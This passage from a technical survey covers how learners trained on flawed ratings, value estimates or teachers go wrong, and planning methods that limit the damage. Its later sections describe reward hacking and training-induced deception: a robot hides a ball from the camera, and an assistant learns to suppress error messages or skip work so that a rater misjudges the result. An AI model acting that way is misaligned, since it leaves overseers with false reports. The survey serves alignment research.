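Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one tends to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, give an example with three alternatives that are all worth 0. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that alternative gets, on average, 0.85 less than estimated. With ten alternatives the expected shortfall is about 1.5, and with a hundred it is about 2.5.

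In that example the choice does no harm, since all the alternatives are equally good. A learner loses reward only when a worse action is rated above a better one. The loss in one state is at most the chosen action's error minus the best action's error. If the ratings are unbiased, the best action's error averages to zero. So when ratings in different states are independent, the expected loss per step is at most the expected disappointment.

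Suppose a rater in the twenty-step task scores each action once in each state, with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 0.02. The hasty action then gets the higher score 24% of the time, and the expected loss over 20 steps is about 0.10. If the task instead has ten different actions that are each as bad as the hasty one, an equally accurate rater gives one of them the top score 68% of the time, and the expected loss rises to about 0.27. Each additional bad action is another chance for an overrated score. This effect could be much stronger for a language model choosing among thousands of possible continuations.

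The disappointment shrinks when the true values are further apart, because the alternative with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. This pattern remained after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in the simulation that produced their original figures.

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian adjustment, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The analyst starts with a prior expectation of how good such alternatives usually are and pulls each estimate towards it, pulling less reliable estimates further. If the prior is right, the expected disappointment disappears. The choice changes only if the alternatives differ in how reliable their estimates are or in what the analyst expected of them. Pulling ten equally noisy scores halfway to the same average leaves the same one on top. The adjustment is most useful when an action the program has tried twice scores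 slightly higher than one it has tried a thousand times.

Some methods that train on groups of recorded attempts value a state by the shortest route to success that any attempt found from there. Ren, Zhu and colleagues point out that a single lucky route can then determine the value, even if most attempts from that state failed. Their own method averages over the continuations, weighting each by how often it occurred.

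### Low training error without low regret

Optimisation moves the learner away from the data and towards whatever the estimates overrate. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) study this for learned rewards, asking whether a reward model with a low average error on its data must lead to a policy with low *regret*, meaning a small loss compared with the best policy.

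For any fixed data distribution that covers all states and actions, a low enough error guarantees low regret. But how low it must be depends on the distribution, and for any fixed error above zero, there are distributions on which a model can have an error that low and still lead to a very bad policy.

If a bad policy's states and actions make up less than 0.1% of the data, a reward model can give the maximum reward along that policy's path and be exactly right everywhere else. With rewards between 0 and 1, the model's average error is below 0.001, yet the bad policy is optimal under the learned reward. More varied data may not help in a large task. If more than 1,000 bad policies share no states and actions, at least one of them must have states and actions that make up less than 0.1% of any data set.

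Fluri and colleagues find similar problems when training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, as developers often do as a precaution when they train language models on human ratings. The penalty discourages behaviour that is rare under the reference policy, but a large enough overestimate of its value can outweigh the penalty.

These results show that harmful reward models can exist at a given error level, but not how often training produces one. A network that generalises well from ordinary cases may not make the harmful error on the rare path. But the average error on the data can't show whether a network makes that error, because the average can be low either way.

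## Can a learner do better than a flawed teacher by looking further ahead?

A greedy learner relies on the rater's estimates at every step, so a rater who is slightly wrong everywhere can mislead it at any step. A learner that plans several actions at once relies on the estimates less often, because it counts the actual rewards from those actions and uses the rater's estimate only for what comes afterwards.

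The rater in the twenty-step task scores every careful action 0.011 too low and every hasty one 0.011 too high. A greedy learner is hasty at all 20 steps and loses 0.40. A learner that plans five actions at a time and looks only at the score after the fifth does better. The rater's error depends only on the latest action, so the plan with the highest score is four careful actions followed by a hasty one. If the learner carries out each plan in full, it is hasty at steps 5, 10 and 15. It is careful at step 20 because the last plan ends with the real result instead of the rater's estimate, so its total loss is 0.06.

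A rater that takes haste as a sign of skill causes more trouble. It rates every unfinished run at 80%, plus one percentage point for each hasty choice so far, so five careful actions at the start score 80% and five hasty ones score 85%. The learner is hasty for 15 steps, until its plans reach the end of the run, and loses 0.30. Looking ahead removes errors about the latest action quickly, but it does little to correct an error that carries over from state to state.

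### Relying on the teacher only after k steps

Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, developed this idea into a training method called THOR. It applies to endless tasks with a discount $\gamma$. Let $\hat V(s)$ be an estimate of the total reward that follows from state $s$. The learner looks for a policy that maximises, from every starting state $s_1$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma^{i-1}r(s_i,a_i)+\gamma^{k}\,\hat V(s_{k+1})\Big].$$

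With $k=1$ this is AggreVaTe's one-step rule. As $k$ grows, the weight on the estimate shrinks to zero and the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap between $\hat V$ and the value of an *optimal* policy. It therefore combines the teacher's errors in acting with its errors in reporting its own value, which the earlier bounds kept separate. A teacher that reports its own value accurately but acts badly still has a large $\varepsilon$.

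The lower bound for $k=1$ comes from a task with two rows of states, where each visit to the good row earns 1 and each visit to the bad row earns nothing. The learner can move to either row from any state, so a good state is worth only 1 more than a bad one. If the value estimates are a little more than 0.5 too low in the good row and equally too high in the bad row, the bad states have the higher estimates. The one-step learner then enters the bad row every time and loses $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 19 out of a possible 20 when $\gamma=0.95$. Since $\varepsilon$ is about 0.5, this loss matches Singh and Yee's upper bound for state values, $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so no better guarantee is possible for one-step imitation.

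For larger $k$, let $L$ be the learner's largest loss from any state. Over the first $k$ steps, a wrong estimate can make the learner prefer a plan that is worse by at most $2\gamma^k\varepsilon$. After that it can lose at most another $L$, discounted by $\gamma^k$. So

$$L\le 2\gamma^k\varepsilon+\gamma^kL,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad L\le\frac{2\gamma^k}{1-\gamma^k}\,\varepsilon.$$

The theorem states this up to a constant, and the constant 2 comes from the proof. At $\gamma=0.95$, the factor $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma^k)$ falls from 19 at $k=1$ to about 1.5 at $k=10$.

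The proof has a gap, however, because it requires one policy that maximises the $k$-step total from every state at once. Sun, Bagnell and Boots assume that such a policy exists if the learner can store a separate action for each state. In the two-row task with $k=2$, no such policy exists. The best two-step plan is to enter the good row and then the bad one. But the best two-step plan from the state reached after the first action begins with the good row, so the policy would have to take two different actions in that state.

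The bound holds for a learner that carries out each $k$-step plan in full before making the next. Many planners instead carry out only the first action and then plan again. For them, the first $k-1$ planned steps shrink the estimate's error to $\gamma^{k-1}\varepsilon$, and Singh and Yee's bound for the last step then gives $2\gamma^k\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The table shows both factors for $\gamma=0.95$, and the loss is at most $2\varepsilon$ times the factor shown.

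| Steps planned, $k$ | Whole plan carried out | New plan after every action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 2 | 9.3 | 18 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 15 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 12 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 7.2 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 1.5 |

The second column falls much more slowly, but these figures are worst cases. In the two-row task, a learner that looks two steps ahead and replans after every action always enters the good row and loses nothing.

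### What the longer view costs

A learner that doesn't know where its actions lead has to find out by trying them, and the number of possible action sequences multiplies with every extra step. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) shows that if a learner can act optimally by counting only the rewards of the next $W$ steps, some algorithm needs at most $H^2|\mathcal{A}|^W$ samples. In the twenty-step task, the only reward comes at the end, so $W$ is 20 and the bound is about 420 million. If a good value estimate made a window of five steps enough, the same formula would give 12,800.

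The THOR experiments used an estimate $\hat V$ with realistic flaws. Sun, Bagnell and Boots trained an expert by reinforcement learning, fitted $\hat V$ to recordings of some of its runs, and then discarded the expert. The estimate was therefore least reliable in states the expert had not visited. They ran each experiment with 25 random seeds and compared THOR with AggreVaTeD, which is THOR with $k=1$, and with the reinforcement learning method that had trained the expert.

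On the jointed arm that has to swing up, THOR worked much better with $k$ above 1 than with $k=1$. When runs lasted 200 steps, it learned faster than reinforcement learning at every $k$ tested, and it also performed significantly better at $k=50$ and $k=100$. On a car that has to rock its way up a hill, one-step imitation ($k=1$) did well on average. Raising $k$ above 1 helped most on four simulated robots with continuous commands, where THOR learned very little with $k=1$. To perform well on those robots, it needed a $k$ of about 20% to 30% of the full horizon.

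With that window, a learner in a run of 1,000 steps would still optimise over 200 to 300 of them, so the estimate shortened the problem but left much of it to reinforcement learning. The right $k$ also depends on $\varepsilon$, which nobody knows in advance, and $k$ was the only setting the experimenters tuned for each task.

The method also needs real rewards inside the window. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the teacher's performance as a "ceiling" for imitation when there is no true reward or other corrective signal. With a longer window, the learner relies on the reward instead of the rater. This is worse if the learner can exploit flaws in the reward, which is why MONA, a method for training on approval, keeps the optimisation horizon short.

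### Reducing the teacher's influence during training

THOR keeps the same $k$ throughout. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method, HuRL, that starts with a short horizon and lengthens it as the learner gains experience. The *heuristic* $h(s)$ is any prior guess at the optimal value of a state, for example a model fitted to old runs. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets how little the learner relies on it. The learner solves a modified task with reward and discount

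$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+(1-\lambda)\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[h(s')],\qquad \tilde\gamma=\lambda\gamma.$$

This is equivalent to a task in which each step has probability $1-\lambda$ of ending the run, in which case the learner receives $h(s')$ in place of the remaining rewards. With $\gamma=0.95$ and $\lambda=0.9$, the effective horizon $1/(1-\lambda\gamma)$ drops from 20 steps to about 7. At $\lambda=0$ the learner is greedy, and at $\lambda=1$ the heuristic has no influence. HuRL raises $\lambda$ towards 1 during training, so a bad heuristic can slow learning but does not change the final objective.

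For any fixed $\lambda$, the learner's loss against the best policy is exactly the sum of two terms, regret and bias. The regret is the loss from solving the modified task imperfectly, summed over the states the learner visits in the original task. A shorter horizon makes the regret easier to reduce. The bias is the loss from solving the modified task instead of the original one, and it is zero at $\lambda=1$.

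Write $\tilde V^{\star}$ for the optimal value in the modified task. The bias is at most

$$(1-\lambda)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}^{\pi^\star}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}(\lambda\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^{\star}(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t)-\tilde V^{\star}(s_t)\big)\Big]\right).$$

The first sum measures how much the heuristic underrates the states on the best policy's path, and the second measures how much it overrates the states on the learner's path.

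If $h$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value everywhere, apart from a constant shift that affects all states equally, the published limit on the bias is $\varepsilon(1-\lambda\gamma)^2/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\lambda=0$ and $\gamma=0.95$ this comes to $400\varepsilon$, about ten times Singh and Yee's limit for the same greedy learner. The looseness comes from the last lines of the proof. An earlier line simplifies to

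$$\frac{2\gamma(1-\lambda)}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon,$$

which agrees with Singh and Yee at $\lambda=0$ and falls in a straight line to zero at $\lambda=1$. With $\lambda=0.9$, the bias is at most $3.8\varepsilon$ instead of $38\varepsilon$.

### Why a pessimistic estimate is safer

Overestimates and underestimates affect the two sums in the bias differently. An underestimate matters only in states the best policy visits, which a good teacher's data cover, while an overestimate matters in any state the learner visits, and the learner tends to choose states with high estimates. Ruling out such overestimates would require the heuristic to be accurate in every state the learner might reach during training.

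A heuristic avoids the second kind of error if, in every state, at least one action satisfies

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[h(s')]\ge h(s).$$

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan call a heuristic *improvable* if its value at each state is no higher than what the learner can get by taking one real step and then relying on the heuristic again. They prove that an improvable $h$ never exceeds $\tilde V^{\star}$, so the second sum cannot be positive.

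Low estimates alone are not enough. In the two-row task, suppose the estimate is 1.01 too low in the good row and exactly right in the bad row. The estimate is never too high, but it is still higher in the bad row than in the good row. It is not improvable, because the bad row's value depends on moving to the good row later, and the good row's estimate is too low to account for that value.

The true values of any policy, even a poor one, are improvable because the best action is at least as good as the policy's average choice. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan illustrate this with a chain of ten states where the best policy always moves right. A random policy earned less from the starting state than a short-sighted policy, but its values rose and fell along the chain much as the optimal values do. At $\lambda=0.5$, HuRL found the best policy using the random policy's values but not using the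 short-sighted policy's values.

By contrast, classical search algorithms such as A* use heuristics that never *underrate* a state, so that the search does not discard the best route. A search program with an exact map can trace an overrated route and correct the estimate before acting, but a learner that doesn't know the environment has to try the route to check it.

In experiments on five simulated robot tasks, with 30 seeds each, HuRL learned faster than the same reinforcement learning algorithm without a heuristic. The gain was minor on a running robot, and on a swimming robot HuRL may have settled on a worse policy. Shortening the horizon with $h=0$ gave no further benefit, which suggests that the information in the learned heuristic mattered. On a hopping robot, a nearly constant $\lambda$ of 0.95 worked best, and performance dropped above 0.98. The experimenters tuned the $\lambda$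 schedule for each robot and heuristic, and they leave open how to choose it automatically from the heuristic's quality.

### When the learner's own predictions are wrong

So far, the rewards inside the window have been real, but a learner that plans with a model of the environment only predicts them, and a longer plan relies on more predictions. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that a learner with an estimated model can find a better policy by planning over a horizon shorter than the true one.

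Their explanation is that shortening the horizon limits complexity, much as limiting the number of terms does in a regression. With a very short horizon, only a few policies can come out as optimal, whatever the model predicts about later steps. A longer horizon allows many more, which raises the chance that some policy looks best only because of errors in the model. This resembles the optimizer's curse, with whole policies in place of single actions. More data reduces the errors, so the best horizon becomes longer. *POMRL* (2022) found in simulated tasks that the best horizon grew with more data, and also when the learner gave more weight to accurate prior knowledge about the environment.

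More recent planners show a similar trade-off. *HaM-World* (2026) kept a trained model fixed and varied only how far ahead the planner looked. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four control tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of them was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the standard setting of 6, and planning took three to five times as long. The planner restarted from a real observation after every action, so its prediction errors built up within each plan but could not build up over the whole run.

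One-step prediction accuracy is a poor guide to how far ahead a learner should plan. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model, a network that predicts what the learner will observe next, on a navigation task. The version with the least accurate one-step predictions was by far the best at long plans. It succeeded in 23 episodes where one of the more accurate versions failed, and failed in only two where that version succeeded. The versions also differed in how much of the past they received, so the difference in accuracy may not have caused this result. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) uses a more direct measure, the prediction error that accumulates around each state. Its method learns to estimate this total and plans further ahead where it is small.

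When a learner's model and rater are both flawed, longer plans therefore help if most of the error comes from the rater's estimates, and shorter plans help if most of it comes from the model.

### A poor teacher who tells the truth

A teacher's values can be accurate and still lead the learner to a bad choice, because they measure how well a run turns out when the teacher finishes it. *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) gives a small example in which the first action chooses between two branches. One branch is very slightly better when the teacher finishes the run, so a learner that relies on the teacher's values takes it. The other is far better if the learner finishes the run itself, but the learner can't discover this from runs that the teacher finishes.

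Their algorithm, LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search), measures both possibilities. It works like AggreVaTe, except that it tries every available action in the state it has reached, and either the teacher (with probability $\beta$) or the learner finishes the run.

Let $\bar\pi$ be a policy drawn at random from the training rounds, and let $\delta$ be the average one-step shortfall that remains after training. For tasks scored at the end, the guarantee in terms of rewards is

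$$\beta\big[J(\pi')-J(\bar\pi)\big]+(1-\beta)\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_h^{\bar\pi}}\big[A_h^{\bar\pi}(s,\pi)\big]\le H\delta,$$

where $A_h^{\bar\pi}(s,\pi)$ is the average advantage of $\pi$'s action. The first term is the learner's shortfall against the teacher. The second adds up what the learner could gain at each step by changing only that decision. If this sum is zero, the policy is *locally optimal*.

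LOLS guarantees that the learner is either close to locally optimal or clearly better than the teacher, but not necessarily both, because the second term can be large when the first is negative. For example, if $\beta=0.5$, $H\delta=0.02$, and the learner beats the teacher by 0.3, the first term is $-0.15$, so the possible one-step gains can still add up to 0.34.

Chang and colleagues prove that in some tasks, any algorithm that improves one decision at a time needs on the order of $2^H$ updates to reach a local optimum, where $H$ is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is about a million updates. A locally optimal policy may still be poor. If a door opens only when the learner turns two keys, a policy that turns neither can be locally optimal, because turning just one brings no gain.

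The experiments tested the method on parsing English sentences, using three teachers. One always chose the best action, another did so only in obvious cases, and the third picked any legal action. The table shows the percentage of words that the trained parser attached to the right parent word. For every result in the table, the learner performed the first part of the run.

| Teacher | Teacher finishes | LOLS, either finishes | Learner finishes |
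|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Arbitrary | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

The last column doesn't use the teacher's continuations, so its spread of 0.7 points roughly indicates the noise. LOLS lost almost nothing when the teacher was bad, whereas relying on the teacher alone lost 15 points. But mixing can lower accuracy when the teacher is good. On labelling words by part of speech, where the teacher was optimal, accuracy was 95.6% with the teacher's continuations and 94.1% with the mixture.

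*Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) adapts LOLS to language models and removes the mixing. Training first uses the teacher's continuations for a set number of rounds and then switches to reinforcement learning, so the developer has to choose the switching point instead of $\beta$.

### Several teachers

Developers often have several imperfect teachers, such as a few hand-written controllers for the same machine. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, rate each state by the teacher who would do best from there:

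$$f^{\max}(s)=\max_k V^{k}(s),$$

where $V^k$ is the true value of teacher $k$. Their algorithm, MAMBA, trains the learner to choose the action with the best reward plus $f^{\max}$ of the next state.

If the learner followed this rule exactly, it would do at least as well as every teacher from every state. If teacher $k$ is the best one in state $s$, taking $k$'s action and then using $f^{\max}$ as the value of the next state gives at least $V^k(s)$, because $f^{\max}$ is never below $V^k$. So $f^{\max}$ is improvable, and the performance difference lemma extends this one-step comparison to the whole run.

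Handing control to the best teacher in each state has the same guarantee but can do much worse. Suppose one teacher in the twenty-step task is careful for ten steps and then hasty for ten, and another is hasty first and then careful. Each succeeds 80% of the time. From step 2 on, the second teacher has fewer hasty choices ahead, so it gets control and stays hasty through step 10. As a result, the combination succeeds in at most 82% of runs. MAMBA's rule compares the two actions at each step and always chooses the careful one.

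The rating $f^{\max}$ still scores each state as if a single teacher will finish the run. Suppose one driver is good on motorways but always crashes in towns, and another is the opposite. A motorway that leads into a town has a value near zero for both, although the two could complete the trip together. The learner discovers this only if it looks far enough ahead to reach the town, where the second driver can take over. MAMBA therefore has a setting $\lambda$ that ranges from 0, for one-step imitation, to 1, for full reinforcement learning. HuRL later generalised this design.

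With one teacher, the program can measure a state's value without bias by letting the teacher finish the run from there. With several, the best one in a given state isn't known in advance, so the program has to fit a model of each teacher's value and take the highest estimate. This tends to favor teachers whose value the model overestimates. In the guarantee, the loss from noise shrinks with more training rounds, but the loss from bias remains.

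The experiments used partly trained networks as teachers. When balancing a pole, the best teacher scored 87 and the worst scored 9. One-step imitation of the best teacher learned quickly and beat that teacher, but fell short of the optimum. Setting $\lambda=0.9$, which is closer to reinforcement learning, scored higher. The intermediate setting $\lambda=0.5$ did worst, so performance doesn't always change steadily between imitation and reinforcement learning. Adding teachers that scored worse than the first generally helped. The benefit was smaller on complex robots, where the program had to estimate up to eight value functions from the same number of runs.

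MAMBA's guarantee is also weak when every teacher is poor in the same states. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) adds the learner's own policy to the set of teachers, so once the learner is better than all the other teachers in some state, it improves on its own value there.

A more basic limit applies to learners that cannot represent what the teacher does. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that being able to ask for an expert's values for any state and action does not improve the learner's statistical guarantees if the expert's policy lies outside the set of policies the learner can choose from. This is a worst-case result, and in the algebra-parsing experiment the teacher's values still helped a network that could not imitate the teacher exactly.

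## Why are systematic rater errors worse than random ones?

Developers often respond to inaccurate ratings by collecting more of them. In the twenty-step task, the extra ratings remove nearly all of the loss that one rater causes but increase the loss that another causes.

Suppose the first rater's scores are right on average, but each is off by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. The learner averages $n$ independent ratings of each action in each state and takes the action with the higher average. The difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of $0.05\sqrt{2/n}$, so the learner chooses the hasty action with probability

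$$p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{-0.02}{0.05\sqrt{2/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Each hasty choice loses 0.02, so the expected loss over 20 steps is $0.4p$.

The second rater's scores vary just as much, but they also contain the fixed error from the earlier examples, which lowers the scores of careful actions by 0.011 and raises those of hasty ones by 0.011. The hasty action then scores 0.002 higher on average than the careful one, so $+0.002$ replaces $-0.02$ in the formula.

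| Ratings per action, $n$ | Expected loss, noise only | Expected loss, noise and fixed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| 400 | almost 0 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 0.40 |

With one rating per action, the noise nearly hides the second rater's bias, so the learner chooses almost at random. As ratings accumulate, the noise averages out and the learner adopts the rater's mistaken preference.

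A fixed error too small to reverse the order of the actions still makes ratings less useful. With an error of 0.009 instead of 0.011, the careful action scores 0.002 higher on average, a tenth of the true difference. The learner needs a hundred times as many ratings to choose that action as reliably as with an unbiased rater.

### Good luck does not repay bad luck

Random errors don't cancel out over the steps of a long task. With one unbiased rating per action, the learner makes about 7.8 hasty choices in 20 steps. A rating error can make it choose the wrong action, but can't make a step go better than the best action would, so no error at step 12 can make up for a loss at step 5. Over thousands of steps, the share of hasty choices would settle near 39%, so a longer task makes the average loss per step more predictable but no smaller.

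Sharing ratings between states does help. If the learner assumes that careful and hasty actions differ by the same amount at every step, it can pool one pair of ratings from each of the 20 steps. Its chance of preferring haste falls to about 10%, and its expected loss falls from 0.16 to 0.04. (It now makes the same choice everywhere, so nine learners in ten lose nothing and the tenth loses 0.40.)

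Pooling can also spread a systematic error. Suppose the rater overrates haste by 0.05 at ten of the steps and rates the other ten correctly. A learner that treats each step separately is hasty at the ten misrated steps and loses 0.20. If it pools the ratings, haste looks better by 0.005 on average, so the learner is hasty at all 20 steps and loses 0.40.

Whether a rater's errors are systematic depends partly on the learner. A rater may hold a fixed but arbitrary opinion about each state, and repeated ratings of that state won't correct it. A learner that pools similar states can still average these errors away if they are unrelated from state to state, but not if they follow a pattern it can learn, such as a preference for long answers.

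### Learning from a noisy teacher

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies a noisy teacher, who recommends actions at random with probabilities that depend on the state. The learner tries to match a policy that always takes the teacher's most likely recommendation. The *margin* in a state is the probability of that recommendation minus the probability of the next most likely one. If there are two actions and the teacher recommends one of them 62.5% of the time, the margin is 0.25.

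If the learner can ask about the same state repeatedly, a moderate margin is enough to make the majority recommendation reliable. With a margin of 0.25 and a hundred recommendations, the majority is wrong only about 0.5% of the time. With a margin of 0.05, the learner needs about 25 times as many recommendations for the same reliability, because the number needed is proportional to the inverse square of the margin.

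Recorded demonstrations are much less useful. Sekhari and colleagues prove that on some tasks, even though the teacher's margin is always above 0.25 on the target's path, any learner without interaction needs on the order of $2^H$ demonstrations to come within 1/8 of the target's performance. A noisy teacher rarely stays on its own preferred path. For example, a teacher who takes the preferred action 62.5% of the time takes it at every step of a 20-step run only about once in 12,000 runs. The demonstrations therefore contain almost no data about the later states on that path. The same result applies to AggreVaTe's measurements, because the noisy teacher finishes each run in that method.

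An interactive learner avoids the exponential cost. It acts, estimates the teacher's probabilities in the state it has reached, and asks for a recommendation only if the estimated margin is small compared with its uncertainty. Let $N_h(m)$ be the number of runs, out of $T$, in which the *target* policy would be in a state with a margin of at most $m$ at step $h$. With a finite set $\mathcal F$ of candidate models for each step and rewards between 0 and 1, the learner's total shortfall over the $T$ runs is at most of order

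$$H\sum_{h=1}^{H}N_h(m)+\frac{H^2\log|\mathcal F|}{m^2}$$

for any choice of $m$, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the teacher model. The first term allows for a ruined run whenever the teacher is unsure at some step. The second covers the recommendations that the learner needs to find the majority elsewhere, and it doesn't grow with $T$, so the average loss per run shrinks.

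The learner's own states don't appear in $N_h(m)$. This matters because a human driver may be confident on ordinary roads but unsure what to do in an emergency that only a beginner would get into. DAgger's standard analysis would require clear advice in that emergency too.

The guarantee covers only random error. Sekhari and colleagues note that the target reflects the teacher's own model and may not be optimal. In the twenty-step task, a teacher who recommends the hasty choice 80% of the time has a margin of 0.6 in every state. That easily meets the condition, so the learner converges on making the hasty choice at all 20 steps.

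Their experiment also depends on this distinction. On a pole-balancing task, they built up to five teachers, each of which acted optimally while the cart was in one range of positions and at random elsewhere. The learner followed whichever teacher it estimated to be most confident. It learned to balance the pole, whereas a version of MAMBA, which had access to rewards, failed with two or more teachers because none of them could finish a run alone. The learner could detect where a teacher was unreliable because the teacher acted at random there, but it would have mistaken a confidently wrong teacher for an expert.

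### Does robustness to label noise apply to biased ratings?

AI safety researchers disagree about how much harm biased ratings do. Pessimists argue that human raters make errors that are regular, predictable and can be described briefly, and that a learner must learn these errors to predict the ratings accurately. On this view, if the learner then searches for the highest rating, it will find the cases that produce the errors.

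The optimistic reply is that biased ratings should reduce performance only a little, because neural networks tolerate many wrong labels. A network can learn to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label stays slightly more common than the most common wrong one.

A systematic error can break that condition. If the twenty noisy labels fall evenly on ten digits, each image has on average three correct labels and two of each wrong one. The correct label has a margin of about 0.05, and with enough images the network learns it, just as the learner does with the unbiased rater in the table. But if most raters mistake a seven with a crossbar for a four, the network will learn to call it a four, and more labels will make it more confident in that answer. The digit result therefore doesn't show that networks tolerate errors that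 make a wrong label the most common one.

Still, rater biases don't always cause serious harm. An error does no damage if it is the same for every action or stays below half the action gap. Biases also do little harm to a network that only classifies ordinary cases. If raters are systematically wrong about 0.1% of those cases, the network that copies them is wrong about 0.1% too.

The picture changes when the learner searches for high ratings. Suppose it draws $N$ candidate outputs and 0.1% of possible outputs are so overrated that any one of them would win. The chance that the learner picks one is

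$$1-0.999^N,$$

which is 0.8% for 8 candidates and 63% for 1,000. This resembles the optimiser's curse, except that a second round of ratings would confirm the winner.

A better argument for optimism is that training may not search very hard for cases that raters overrate. Language models learn most of their abilities by predicting text, and the usual penalty for moving away from the original model limits how much ratings change them. Pessimists answer that a model trained on so much human writing is likely to be good at predicting raters' mistakes, and Fluri and colleagues showed that the penalty can fail. The size of the harm therefore depends on how far a particular training method pushes the learner towards rare, overrated cases, and the digit experiments don't measure this.

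### What the rater cannot see

Some systematic errors arise because the rater sees only part of what happened. In an early experiment, a simulated robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and a ball, so that it seemed to have grasped the ball. More ratings from the same camera angle would have repeated the mistake.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes training in such cases. In its model, the rater sees observations from a run, forms a belief about what really happened, and compares runs by the total reward expected under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, standard training finds a policy that maximizes the apparent total reward $\hat J(\pi)$ instead of the true total $J(\pi)$.

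Let $E^{+}(\pi)$ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates runs of $\pi$, counting underestimated runs as zero, and let $E^{-}(\pi)$ be the average underestimate, defined the same way. Then

$$\hat J(\pi)=J(\pi)+E^{+}(\pi)-E^{-}(\pi).$$

If the trained policy has a higher apparent total than the truly best policy but a lower true total, its $E^{+}-E^{-}$ must be higher. Either it makes the rater overestimate more, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*, or it gives up real reward to make the rater underestimate less, which they call *overjustification*. They prove that at least one of the two must occur when each state always produces the same observation. "Deceptive" here means only that training rewards the false impression, not that the policy intends to deceive.

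Overjustification can waste a lot of effort. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends each weekly hour with an adviser proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs two software packages and a rater reads the log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention the second package, the rater thinks the assistant either never tried to install it or failed and hid the error. A rater who rarely suspects a hidden error prefers this log to one that shows the error message, so the assistant learns to hide its errors.

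A more suspicious rater may cause a different problem. In another example, a successful installation normally produces no message, but the assistant can produce a long log proving that it worked, which the rater dislikes reading. In a simulation, when the rater believed there was only a 10% chance that silence meant success, the assistant produced the long log every time. When the rater put the chance at 90%, the assistant learned to skip the installation.

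Modelling the rater's limited view might make it possible to correct for it. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater whose beliefs the training program knew exactly. The program found the best policy in three out of four settings where standard training failed, although the researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck.

Their theory explains why the correction can fail. If two outcomes look identical to the rater, the ratings depend only on the average of their values, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. Suppose the rater considers them equally likely and the average is 5. The true values could be 5 and 5, 10 and 0, or 0 and 10, and the ratings would be the same, so the developer can't distinguish these cases by collecting more comparisons. The developer has to show the rater more or get information about the outcomes in some other way.

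### When checking increases confidence in a wrong answer

Access to more information doesn't guarantee a better rating. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery, and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a probability for each answer, then read an answer by GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. They revised their probabilities, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final judgement.

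Half the participants also received a list of questions, written by the same model, to guide their research. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for participants without the list, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model was right 75% of the time, so participants as a group did no better than if they had accepted every answer without checking.

In both groups, research increased participants' average confidence in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Many wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for correct ones, so the research helped somewhat. Domain experts judged that only 39% of the guiding questions for the wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert to the correct answer.

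Some of this increase may be reasonable, because confidence in a source that is usually right should rise a little when a search finds no contradiction. The mistake is to overestimate how likely a layperson's 20-minute search was to find a contradiction if there was one. The experiment had no group that did the research without first seeing the model's answer, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. It also used an old model and raters without expertise, and Recchia and colleagues caution that the effect may not generalise to stronger methods of oversight.

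In an earlier experiment, 192 participants could talk freely with a weaker model before answering. They were right 69% of the time, while the model alone was right 75%. Participants who also saw the model's arguments for both answers reached 73%, not significantly different from the model alone.

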